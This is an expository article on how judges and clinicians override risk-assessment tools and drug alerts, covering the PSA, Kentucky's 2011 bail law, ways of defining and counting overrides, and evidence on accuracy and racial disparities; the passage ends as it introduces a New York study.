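# Human overrides of algorithmic recommendations in bail, sentencing and clinical decisions

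## Risk scores, clinical alerts and what counts as an override

An override is a human decision that goes against a computer tool's advice. Overrides happen every day in courts and hospitals. A judge setting bail may see a rating of the defendant's chance of missing court, and a doctor ordering a drug may get a warning that it reacts badly with another one the patient takes. Both can reject the tool's advice. Since about 2000, researchers in economics, criminology and medicine have counted overrides and tried, with more difficulty, to find out whether they make decisions better or worse.

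The right to override usually serves as a safeguard because a person can stop the tool's errors. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. They note that a person may have information unavailable to the software, but may also bring back the biases and mistakes that led the court to adopt software in the first place. Determining which happens more often requires first defining whom the tool advises, what it recommends, and what counts as an override.

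### Bail: from an arrest to a piece of advice

After an arrest in the United States, a judge or a court commissioner (a judicial officer who handles early hearings) decides how the defendant will spend the time before trial, but does not rule on guilt. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in Dane County, Wisconsin. The commissioner there chooses between a signature bond, which costs the defendant nothing, and cash bail, which frees him only once he deposits a stated sum. The commissioner can also add conditions, such as regular check-ins with a supervising office. Elsewhere a judge may also refuse release, though the Constitution makes release the norm and detention the exception, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment*. In the city that Angelova and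 colleagues studied, hearings were held over a video link from the jail and generally lasted under five minutes, and the judge had usually decided from a written report before the hearing began.

WisContext's *Data-Driven Tools Increasingly Aid Judges In Pretrial Jail Decisions* (2019) describes a May 2018 hearing in Dane County. Eddie Armstrong, 27, had spent eleven days in jail. He had three open misdemeanor cases, one over a fight with his fiancée, and had already missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash, and his public defender asked for a signature bond. The commissioner, Brian Asmus, had scores from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which were 3 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest and 4 out of 6 for risk of missing court, with no warning of violence. The scores came with advice to grant a signature bond without conditions. Asmus called it "a close call"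 and followed the advice.

The PSA, which the foundation Arnold Ventures paid to develop, was then the most common tool of its kind in the country. It is simpler than the word "algorithm" suggests. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors: age at arrest, a violent current charge, another pending charge, prior misdemeanor convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and a prior sentence to incarceration. The PSA does not consider job, address, family or drug use. The score for failure to appear uses four inputs, the score for new arrest uses seven, and the flag for new violent arrest uses five.

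The *PSA Scoring Grids* from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) list the points for each input. Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting while an earlier charge is still open, and he has one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date from last year. For failure to appear, he gets 1 point for the open charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date, for a total of 4. For new arrest, he gets 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the open charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date, for a total of 7. If he were 23 with the same record, his new arrest total would be 5. Conversion tables then turn these two totals into scores from 1 (lowest risk) to 6, and the points for violence into a yes or a no.

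The PSA on its own does not recommend release, detention or any condition of release, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*. The recommendation comes from a local table with the two scores along its edges and a release level in most of its cells. Local judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers, police and others fill in the cells.

Jurisdictions fill in their tables differently. The Montana Judicial Branch's *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026) puts a defendant with Armstrong's scores at Release Level 1, which brings court reminders and no check-ins. Tuolumne County (2024), in California, puts the same pair of scores at Level 2. The expected behavior is nearly the same: Montana's table gives such a defendant a 70% chance of appearing in court and a 75% chance of staying free of arrest, and Tuolumne's gives 73% and 78%. The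 levels differ because of local policy, and other places add more policy choices. The City of New Orleans moves anyone with the violence flag up one risk level. Mesa County, Colorado, whose table the Bureau of Justice Assistance in the US Justice Department reprints as a sample, combines risk with the seriousness of the charge.

### Sentencing and drug orders

At sentencing, the defendant has already been convicted, and the advice concerns punishment. In Virginia, an official fills in a worksheet before the hearing for people convicted of certain drug and property crimes, and the worksheet recommends a lighter sanction instead of prison for those who score below a cutoff. A sentencing judge may pursue several aims, and the tools often cover only some of them. The judge's task is narrower at bail, where the law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied lets judges weigh only the risk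 of missed court and new arrest.

When a clinician enters an order on a computer, software checks it against the patient's record and a drug database and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such systems. The alerts concerned allergies, drug interactions, doses, duplicates of a drug the patient already takes, poor kidney function, old age, pregnancy, and drugs for which the hospital prefers a substitute. The clinician can cancel the order, change it, or proceed, in which case many systems prompt for a reason. In bail, judges get a recommendation, lenient or strict, for every defendant the tool covers, but clinicians get one only when the software finds a possible problem. This difference matters when counting overrides, because every recommendation a clinician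 sees is against what she was about to do.

### Prediction, recommendation, decision

At Armstrong's hearing, the PSA supplied two predictions, and Dane County's own table, the Decision Making Framework (the "DMF" in the title of the Danser report), combined them with state law, local values and available resources to recommend a signature bond. The newspaper account attributes the recommendation to the PSA. This mistake is common and mostly harmless, but it hides the step at which somebody chose how much risk to accept.

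In Angelova and colleagues' model, a tool computes a score a(x) from the facts x that it uses. The designer picks a threshold s, and the tool recommends release whenever a(x) is no greater than s. The judge forms her own risk estimate h from the score, the recommendation, the same facts and whatever else she knows, and releases when h is no greater than her own threshold t. Data can improve a(x) but cannot alone determine s, which reflects a preference about how many people to hold to prevent a given amount of trouble.

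The recommendation also affects decisions independently of the prediction behind it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. For a drug alert, the prediction might be that two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding, the recommendation might be to avoid the pair or monitor the patient, and the decision is the final order. A judge or clinician can fully accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation.

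### Counting overrides

An override here is a final decision that differs from the recommendation, and the override rate is the share of recommendations the decision-maker does not follow. A harsh override means more detention or punishment than the tool recommends, and a lenient override means less. If Asmus had set the $300, that would have been a harsh override.

Studies should report the direction of overrides as well as the rate. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020, in a city that had built its own tool, which recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of the defendants the tool recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. The overall override rate was 18%, which doesn't show that judges rejected more than half of the detention recommendations.

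Even a clear definition of an override can be hard to apply to records, partly because of money bail. Angelova and colleagues classify defendants as released or detained, and they count a defendant who cannot pay bail as detained. Two people with the same recommendation and the same bail can therefore be classified differently because only one had the money. That is reasonable for their purpose, which is predicting misconduct among people who are released, but it is a less accurate description of what judges meant to do.

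Changes to the table also make override rates hard to compare. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Best Practices in Pretrial* (2021) advised courts to drop recommendations of detention and money bail from their tables. The reason for dropping detention is that federal and state law determine who is eligible for it, and judges use the table only after deciding on release. But a judge who detains someone under such a table has gone against no recommendation on paper, so override rates from counties with and without detention in their tables do not measure the same thing.

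Drug alert logs can record agreement as an override. Poly and colleagues list "will monitor as recommended" and "will adjust dose as recommended" among the most common reasons clinicians give for overriding. The log counts an override because the order went through, but the clinician says she is following the recommendation, which is not an override under the definition above. The average override rates in their review range from 46.2% to 96.2%, and include an unknown share of such cases.

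Some overrides are silent, meaning that the clinician closes the alert window without explanation. The override reasons that Poly and colleagues tabulate include "unknown" and "other" with no accompanying text. Such records barely distinguish a considered refusal from a reflexive click, and reflexive clicks become more likely as irrelevant alerts accumulate, an effect known in the medical literature as alert fatigue. Similarly, a judge may never look at the risk score sheet. Some of her decisions will match the recommendation by chance, and the rest will count as overrides although she never considered any advice.

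### Three reasons to override

The best reason to override a tool is having information that the tool lacks. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, gave the classic statement of this in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In his example, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the movies tonight, but an observer learns that he has just broken his leg. The observer is right to disregard the prediction.

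The broken-leg case is easy because the fact is both rare and obviously relevant. The data behind the formula probably contained no broken legs, so more careful fitting would not have helped, and nobody needs a study to see that a man with a fresh fracture stays home. Most facts that a judge can see and a tool cannot are not like this. Angelova and colleagues call all of them private information, whether or not they help to predict anything. Their examples range from useful facts, such as the aggravating factors that pretrial officers noted in about a tenth of their cases (mostly a perceived threat of harm to the community), to useless ones, such as the result of the local football team's latest game. Meehl did not offer the broken leg as a general license to override formulas. His book surveyed about twenty comparisons of clinicians with formulas, and in nearly all of them the formula did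 as well or better.

People also override a tool because they have goals that it was not built to serve. These overrides don't involve a bad prediction. In the simplest case, a judge accepts the tool's risk estimate but tolerates less risk. A judge may also care about something the score leaves out. A defendant with no record who is charged with first-degree violence will get very low PSA scores, because the tool mostly counts criminal record. A judge who puts him under close supervision may well believe that he is unlikely to offend but think the possible harm too serious to rely on court reminders. Clinicians do the same when they override an allergy alert by entering "no reasonable alternatives" or "benefit outweighs risk", since the alert covers the allergy but not the disease that the drug treats.

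The remaining reason for overrides is inconsistency, which adds neither knowledge nor a purpose to the decision. The same judge may decide the same facts differently on another day because of her mood, the previous case or a football result.

An override may reflect a different preference about how many people to release, information the tool lacks, or error. All three look alike in the record, and the reason entered is weak evidence of which one applies. Angelova and colleagues separate preference from skill by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge ranks defendants as the tool does but prefers to release fewer, the misconduct rate among those she releases will match the tool's. If her rate is lower, she is ranking defendants better than the tool, perhaps because she notices unusual facts it doesn't consider. If it is higher, she is ranking them worse, through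 inconsistency or through confidence in facts that don't predict misconduct. The comparison doesn't by itself show why she ranks them better or worse.

### The reviewer as a filter

Suppose now that the person's job is purely to catch bad advice. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong. Let c be the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and f the false-override rate, the share of right ones that she overrides. If there are only two options, such as release and detain, then overriding wrong advice gives a right decision and overriding right advice gives a wrong one. The share of wrong decisions after review is

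e − ec + (1 − e)f

that is, the errors in the advice, less those she catches, plus those she introduces. Review helps only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f.

Take 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Without review there are 100 errors. The table compares three reviewers.

| Reviewer | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides 180 at random | 18 | 162 | 244 |
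| Overrides 180, half of them wrong advice | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Overrides 60, mostly wrong advice | 50 | 10 | 60 |

The random reviewer more than doubles the errors, from 100 to 244. The reviewer who catches 90 of the 100 bad recommendations also overrides 90 of the 900 good ones, so the total number of errors doesn't change. The reviewer who misses half of the bad recommendations does best. The first two reviewers both override 18% of recommendations, the same rate as the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, yet their totals differ by 144 errors. The override rate alone is therefore not evidence of either good or bad review.

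When there are only two options, review helps if more than half of the overrides are right. This is harder to achieve with a more accurate tool. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, the reviewer must override wrong recommendations at more than nine times the rate of correct ones, and if one in a hundred is wrong, at more than ninety-nine times the rate. The same reviewer, with the same attention and skill, can therefore improve decisions when the tool is poor but make them worse when it is good.

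The formula can slightly overstate how well reviewers do when there are more than two options, as with doses or release conditions, because a reviewer can reject bad advice and choose something equally bad.

### Wrong advice or bad luck

All this assumes that somebody can tell which recommendations were wrong. A tool might recommend releasing a defendant with a 30% risk of arrest before trial, close to the 32% that Tuolumne County's table implies for a score of 4 on new arrest. If the judge follows the recommendation and the police arrest the defendant again a month later, that arrest alone doesn't show that the recommendation was wrong.

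A recommendation to release a defendant who is later arrested was wrong in hindsight, but it may have been right given the information available. Suppose nobody can tell 100 defendants apart, and 30 of them would be arrested if released. Detaining them all would needlessly jail the other 70. If the two mistakes are equally bad, release is the better recommendation for every defendant, even though it will look wrong in 30 cases. A reviewer could identify those 30 only with facts that distinguish them from the other 70. Without such facts, a low catch rate measured by outcomes reflects the limits of prediction, not the reviewer's negligence. A decision can also be bad even if it turns out well, as when a judge releases a man despite credible information that he plans to flee, and he attends every hearing.

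Researchers on bail and on drug alerts judge overrides by different standards. Bail researchers mostly use outcomes, meaning arrests and missed hearings, and rely on thousands of cases to average out chance. They have no outcomes for people who stayed in jail, which is known as the selective labels problem. Drug researchers ask pharmacists or physicians to read the patient's record and judge whether the override was justified. This comes closer to judging the decision on the information available, but the result depends on the panel. Reviewers in the studies that Poly and colleagues collected agreed well with each other (a kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect), though reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Catch rates from bail and hospital studies therefore measure different things.

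Whether a recommendation turned out to be right also depends on how the outcome is defined. Two months after his release, Armstrong came to court with no new crimes on his record. In October he missed a 10 a.m. hearing because he thought it was in the afternoon, but he came later that day and the court cancelled the warrant it had planned. The PSA counts an absence as a failure to appear only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar, so by that definition he probably never failed to appear, and the advice to release him was right. The advice would be wrong under a stricter definition that counted any missed hearing.

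The last complication is that few people would weigh a needless detention and a new arrest equally, though both are errors. For the hundred defendants with a 30% risk of arrest, release remains the better advice until one arrest counts for more than 70/30, or about 2.3, needless detentions. Judges may set that ratio differently from the committee that wrote the table. Nicholas McNamara, a Dane County judge, told WisContext about the first man he released for being too poor to pay his bail, in 2009. Eight hours later the man stabbed his own brother. When a defendant who would have returned to court loses his job while waiting in jail, it makes that kind of impression only on his family.

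The filter formula weights each of its two terms by the harm of that kind of error, and these weights can reverse the conclusion. Suppose 800 of 1,000 drug alerts are false alarms. A clinician who obeys every alert makes 800 needless changes of prescription, while one who dismisses them all unread ignores 200 valid warnings. Dismissing them all produces fewer errors, but it does more harm overall if an ignored warning is more than four times as harmful as a needless change.

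## How often bail judges depart from the recommendation, and what moves them

In 2011 the Kentucky legislature decided how much pretrial risk the state should accept and advised judges accordingly. Over the next two years, judges rejected that advice in about half the cases it covered. Kentucky is the best place to study why, because the risk scores were already in use and did not change when the legislature introduced the advice.

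### The Kentucky law

Kentucky has scored arrested people since 1976. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reproduces the version in use in 2011, a list of twelve yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was open added 7 points. The lack of a verified local address, a misdemeanor conviction, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2 points each, and a felony conviction added 1. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 to 24 as high. A man with the first four of these factors would have scored 13, a moderate risk, and a felony conviction would have raised him to 14, a high risk.

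A pretrial officer, who works for the courts, interviewed the defendant after booking and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The judge heard the charges, the police account and sometimes the risk level, but never the points, and decided in a few minutes without seeing the defendant. The main choice was whether to require money. Kentucky bans commercial bail agents, so a defendant who can't raise the sum can't pay a company to post it. McKay describes Keith White, whom police in Fayette County arrested in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White couldn't pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before trial.

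House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011, after a decade of sharp growth in the number of people behind bars in Kentucky. It required officers to report a defendant's risk level when they phoned the judge, which they had previously been free to leave out. It also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who still wanted to require money had to give the officer a reason, though a couple of words, such as "flight risk", were enough. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so every override in Kentucky was harsher than the recommendation.

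The legislature wanted far more defendants released without money bail than judges had been releasing. In the months before the law, 90% of cases fell in the low or moderate groups, but judges released only 32% of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching existing practice would have been 4 points on the same twelve-question score, not 14.

### What judges did with the advice

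Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* was the first study of the law. By her account, there was virtually no evidence at the time on how such tools affect jailing, crime or racial gaps. The Intercept (2020) reports that she found a 13 percentage point rise in the share of people released without posting bail in the months after the law, with a larger rise among those at low or moderate risk, and that more than half of the gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the reporter.

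If judges had followed the recommendation every time, the share of defendants released without money bail would have risen from 32% to at least 90%. The actual rise was less than a quarter as large, even at its peak. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a policy brief that takes Kentucky as one of its two cases, conclude that the effects of these tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, told The Intercept that judges were "overriding the findings" of the tool. Strictly, they were overriding its recommendation, since a judge who is told a defendant is "moderate risk" and sets bail at $1,000 may still accept the finding.

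Albright's figures suggest that judges overrode the recommendation in roughly 54% of low- and moderate-risk cases in the two years to June 2013. Before the law, 31% of these cases ended in release without money bail, and the rate rose by about 15 percentage points afterwards. The override rate varied a lot with the risk score. For defendants with 0 points, the share released without money bail rose from 60% to about 75%, so judges overrode the recommendation for about one in four. For defendants with 13 points, the share rose from 18% to about 28%, so judges overrode it for nearly three in four. The judges did not know the scores, but they could hear how much the officer had to report about a defendant's past.

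The most surprising overrides concern people with 0 points who were charged only with a misdemeanor. They had no convictions, missed court dates or open cases, but judges still required money bail from about one in five of them.

Kentucky has also taken some release decisions away from judges. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a program that automatically released low-level arrestees without bail. The program cut their total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points and new arrests by 0.7 points, though the rise in arrests was too small to distinguish from no change. The program covered only minor cases, so its results don't show what would have happened if judges had followed the recommendation for people with 12 or 13 points.

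### Separating the advice from the score

Courts usually introduce a risk tool's scores and its advice together, so nobody can tell which of them changed judges' behavior. Kentucky kept its scoring rules fixed from March 18, 2011 to June 30, 2013, but introduced the advice in June 2011 and applied it only to defendants who scored below 14 points. Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions from that period. The court records held only the risk levels, so she rebuilt each defendant's points from the answers to the twelve questions. This let her distinguish, for example, a defendant with 13 points from one with 6, although the judge heard "moderate" for both.

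Albright began by comparing groups over time. Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. This comparison works if nothing else changed for only one of the groups in June 2011. But the same law also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, which would have removed many easy cases from the judges' calls, so she dropped every offense that this change affected.

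The effect of the other change is harder to remove. Officers now had to report the risk level, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time, and their new leniency could be a response to the score. To account for this, Albright compared defendants on either side of the 14-point cut-off. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get a lenient decision than those just above. Only part of that gap comes from the advice, because the reported risk level also changes from "moderate" to "high" at the cut-off, and the share of defendants with a felony conviction jumps from about 40% to 60%. Both of these differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, so subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points for the advice. Judges gave lenient decisions to only 16% of defendants who scored 14, so this is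 an increase of about 40%.

That figure is still too high if some judges did not hear the risk level before the law. Albright estimated how many did from the line between low and moderate risk, where the advice is the same on both sides and only the label changes. The gap in lenient decisions at that line was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after. If every judge heard the label afterwards, the ratio of the two, 0.80, is the share of cases in which judges had used it before. In the other fifth of cases, the label was new. The effect of the advice, R, is then

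R = 6.2 − 0.20 × L

where L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high" for a defendant near the cut-off. L can't be less than zero, and the old 6.5-point gap implies that it can't be more than 8.1. So R lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is the 30 to 40% increase that Albright reports for marginal cases.

Albright's earlier draft gave a larger effect. It put the two gaps at the cut-off at 13.7 and 6.1 points, which made the effect 7.6 points, or almost 50%, and McKay's article uses that figure. The draft also corrected for judges who had not used the label, which lowered the effect to 6.2 points.

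The true uncertainty is wider than the 30 to 40% range, which reflects uncertainty about L but leaves out statistical noise. That noise is considerable because fewer than three months of data precede the law. The estimate also depends on the assumption that judges used the label equally often at both lines, and an officer might well have been more careful to mention it when the level was high. The change is also small in absolute terms, because the percentage applies to a small base. Most defendants just under the cut-off got money bail both before and after the law.

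Albright's other check looks at people with 0 points and a misdemeanor charge, whose low risk is already obvious to a judge from the call, without the label "low risk". If the recommendation worked only by passing on the score, decisions in these cases should not have changed, but lenient decisions rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%. This result is more persuasive than the first because it doesn't depend on estimating how often judges had heard the label.

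### Does advice protect the judge?

Albright's explanation is that everyone can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody will ever know if a detained defendant would have behaved perfectly. A recommendation to release protects the judge by shifting part of the blame for a bad outcome to whoever wrote the recommendation. In Kentucky, Albright told McKay, that was the legislature.

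In Albright's model, p is the chance that a defendant misbehaves if released without money bail, and M is the blame the judge then suffers. The chance that money bail keeps him in jail is q, and D is the burden on the judge of having jailed him. Albright assumes that a judge who required money bail escapes blame even if the defendant pays, leaves jail and reoffends. The judge therefore requires money bail when the expected blame from releasing him without it, pM, is greater than the expected burden of jailing him, qD.

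Suppose money bail keeps half of defendants in jail, and a judge considers the blame for a bad release four times as bad as a detention. She requires money bail whenever the risk is above 12.5%. If the legislature then recommends release, and the blame she expects falls to 2.5 times as bad as a detention, her threshold rises to 20%. She now releases a defendant with a 15% risk without money bail, although she has learned nothing new about him.

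This model fits the broad pattern. It predicts no change for high-risk defendants, about whom the legislature gave no advice, and a rise for the others. Albright found increases of 10 to 20 points at every score from 0 to 13. If judges had treated the advice only as information about risk, those who already knew the risk level would not have changed their decisions.

Anecdotal evidence also suggests that decision-makers think in these terms. Albright quotes a report that judges in New York City "routinely stated" that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal after his office sought low bail for a man who then killed six people. Part of the complaint was that the bail didn't match the man's risk assessment. In that case, harsh advice made leniency more dangerous for the official, which is consistent with the theory.

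But none of this shows that blame is the mechanism in Kentucky, and Albright claims only that her results are consistent with it. At least two other explanations fit. Judges may have deferred to the legislature because they thought it had the authority to set the policy, without worrying about their reputations. Or the law may have worked as a default. Before June 2011 judges could require money bail out of habit. Afterwards they had to give a reason, which took only seconds but might have been enough to make them reconsider.

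The results for the lowest-risk defendants suggest that judges treat the recommendation more as a default than as protection from blame. Judges have the least to fear from releasing a first-time misdemeanant, so protection from blame should matter least there, yet lenient decisions rose by at least as many percentage points for people with a risk score of 0 as for people with a score of 13. This isn't decisive, because the size of the rise also depends on how many judges were close to changing their minds about each group.

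The cover explanation doesn't easily account for the fading that Stevenson found either. The law was still in force in 2016, and a judge could still have pointed to it after a bad release. Either the law protected judges less than they first expected, or much of the early response was to its novelty and the attention around it. Albright's data end in June 2013, so they can't show which is right. Kentucky replaced its own score with the PSA the following month, so some of the later fading may also be a reaction to a different tool.

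There is less evidence from outside the courts. Albright cites David Hausman's work on US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by half after the agency's risk tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the loss of that recommendation.

### Judges before an election

If fear of blame influences judges, they should follow harsh advice more closely when voters are paying attention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, tested this with bail judges who run in competitive partisan elections. Judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the election, and their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterward.

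An election date doesn't help predict whether a particular defendant will come to court, so the quality of the advice was presumably the same a month before the vote as a month after. But being seen to ignore the advice was riskier for judges before the vote, which Albright's model represents as a temporary rise in M. If a judge releases a defendant against a recommendation to detain him and he is arrested in the last week of her campaign, her opponent can use the case in an advertisement.

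The election study is therefore better evidence than Kentucky that a judge's own interests affect overrides, but weaker evidence about the effect of the advice itself. Judges who become stricter with everyone before an election will agree more often with recommendations to detain, even if they ignore the tool.

Pretrial misconduct rates hardly changed around the elections. Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny, at least in this form, doesn't lead judges to use the algorithm more effectively. But the change concerned high-risk defendants, and if they were a small part of the caseload, detaining more of them would lower the overall misconduct rate only slightly, even if it prevented some crimes. Still, if judges' ordinary overrides of detention advice had been serious mistakes, misconduct should have fallen noticeably when judges made fewer of them.

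### Black and white defendants with the same score

Albright's earlier draft also reports the effect of the Kentucky advice by race. Before the law, 30% of Black defendants and 31% of white defendants at low or moderate risk got lenient decisions. Afterwards the rate rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. These figures imply that judges overrode the advice in about 51% of white defendants' cases and 61% of Black defendants' cases. The gap also appears between Black and white defendants with identical scores, but there was no consistent gap above the cut-off, where judges got no advice.

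Even if judges had always followed the advice, Black defendants would have been less likely than white defendants to get a lenient decision, because they had higher scores on average, mainly from missed court dates and from felony and violent convictions. According to Albright's slides, the gap would have been 3.3 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation and required money from everyone at high risk. The actual gap was 9.3 points, with 36.7% of Black defendants and 46% of white defendants getting a lenient decision, so most of it came from how judges responded to the advice.

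A statewide racial gap could arise without any judge treating two similar defendants differently. Suppose one judge requires money from 40% of low-risk defendants and another from 70%, each regardless of race. If the first sits in a county with few Black residents and the second in a county with many, low-risk Black defendants in the state as a whole will have to post money more often than low-risk white defendants, even though there is no racial gap within either judge's cases. This could easily happen in Kentucky, where fewer than 5% of defendants are Black in more than half of the counties and more than 30% are in a handful.

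Albright tested for this by allowing each judge's leniency to differ before and after the law, and above and below the cut-off. The extra effect for white defendants, 8 points in the original comparison, shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Allowing leniency to differ by county instead gave similar results, since judges rarely move. According to Albright, Stevenson had found the same for pretrial release, where the law had no remaining effect on racial disparities once the analysis allowed courts to change in different ways. So most of the gap comes from differences between judges, though the data can't rule out a small difference within the same judge's decisions.

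Judges with more Black defendants followed the advice less, and it is unclear why. Among 114 judges who handled 97.5% of the cases, those whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher responded to the law about 4 points less. Albright controlled for the judges' race, sex, experience, contested elections and earlier misconduct rates, and for county population and crime. The size of the relationship stayed about the same, but it lost statistical significance once she controlled for whether the county was rural. She suggests that advice gives judges less political cover in racially mixed places, but it could as easily be that city and rural judges differ in ways unrelated to cover. The April 2025 version of the paper omits the racial analysis, so the evidence comes only from the draft and the slides.

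A Black defendant in Louisville is no better off because his judge is equally strict with white defendants in the same court. But the source of the gap matters for fixing it. Training judges to treat similar defendants alike would do little about a gap between counties, while getting strict counties to follow the recommendations more often would narrow it.

### Why override rates from different places don't compare

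The table sets the rates that Albright's figures imply for Kentucky beside those that Angelova and colleagues measured in their mid-Atlantic city.

| Place and cases | Advice | What counts as an override | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 2011–2013, all low- and moderate-risk cases | No money bail | Judge requires money or detains | About 54% |
| Kentucky, defendants with 13 points | No money bail | Judge requires money or detains | About 72% |
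| Kentucky, misdemeanor defendants with 0 points | No money bail | Judge requires money or detains | About 20% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, 2016–2020, advice to detain | Detention | Defendant gets out | 54% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, 2016–2020, advice to release | Release | Defendant stays in jail | 12% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, 2016–2020, all advice | Detention or release | Either of the above | 18% |

The 54% figure for Kentucky refers to judges who were harsher than the recommendation, while the 54% figure for the mid-Atlantic city refers to judges who were more lenient.

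The definition of an override also varies. Suppose a judge sets bail at $200 for a defendant whom the tool recommends releasing, and he pays it. This is an override under Kentucky's definition, because the recommendation was not to require money, but not under the mid-Atlantic city's, because he was released. If he can't pay, it is an override under both. Kentucky's override rate would probably be lower under the city's definition, though by how much depends on how many defendants paid. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the recommendation covers conditions such as check-ins as well as cash, so a commissioner can follow only part of it.

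The choice of cut-off also affects the override rate, even if judges decide cases the same way. The Kentucky legislature set its line at 14 points, far above where judges had been drawing theirs. If it had set the line at 4, the advice would have covered mostly people whom judges were already willing to release without money bail, and the override rate would have been much lower. A high rate may therefore mean only that policymakers asked for a large change.

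The override rate also doesn't measure how much the advice influences judges. Kentucky judges gave lenient decisions to 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants before there was any advice. When that share rose to about 46%, two thirds of the apparent compliance consisted of decisions that judges would have made anyway. In a county whose judges already agreed with the local table, overrides would be rare even though the advice had no effect. For this reason, some researchers instead measure how decisions change when a tool is introduced. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) does this for bond decisions in a large Texas county.

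Overall money bail rates are easy to mistake for override rates. According to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*, nearly 60% of cases in the state are subject to money bail before trial. That share includes high-risk defendants, for whom the 2011 law made no recommendation, so requiring money from them was not an override.

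## Are bail overrides more accurate than the score?

Whether a judge was right to reject a recommendation depends on what the defendant would have done if released. This is unknown for defendants who were detained, because people in jail cannot miss a hearing and have little opportunity to commit a new crime. Any comparison between judges and a risk tool must first account for these missing outcomes, because the tool would release some of the people the judges detained.

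### The missing outcomes

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants with low scores, and 12 of the 80 miss court or get arrested again, which bail researchers call misconduct. The misconduct rate among the people he released is 15%, but if he had released all 100, it could have been anywhere from 12% to 32%. If none of the 20 he jailed would have misbehaved, the rate for all 100 is 12%, and he jailed 20 people for nothing. If all 20 would have, the rate is 32%, and he could hardly have chosen better. No one can tell from his records which is true, a difficulty known as the selective labels problem.

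A more lenient judge's results can narrow the range. Suppose she gets another 100 defendants with low scores, releases 98 and sees 16 cases of misconduct. Only two outcomes are missing, so the true rate for her group is between 16% and 18%. If the two groups were alike, the first judge's group has about the same rate, so 4 to 6 of the 20 people he jailed would have misbehaved. That is 20% to 30% of them, compared with 15% of those he released. The people he jailed were somewhat riskier, but 14 to 16 of them would not have misbehaved.

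The reasoning fails if the judges' defendants differ. If the strict judge works on Saturday nights and the lenient one on weekday mornings, her defendants may be safer, and her 16% to 18% can't be applied to his. Court schedules often happen to prevent this problem. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the court sat around the clock, every day, and about 60 judges took turns. People arrested at the same time and place got whichever judge was on duty. When the researchers compared defendants within the same shift and period, they found no relation between a defendant's recorded characteristics and the judge he got.

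They also calculated what they could have concluded without this near-random assignment. They assumed first that every jailed defendant would have behaved well, then that every one would have misbehaved, and found that the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

If a tool would jail a defendant whom the judge released, researchers can look up what he did. They have to estimate the outcome only when the tool would release somebody whom the judge jailed. So it is much easier to test a rule that only jails more people than one that also releases some of those the judge jailed.

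### A simulated rule for New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) started the current argument by comparing New York City judges with a computer program that none of them had seen. Their 2017 working paper has the details, and its headline figures differ from the published ones by a tenth of a point.

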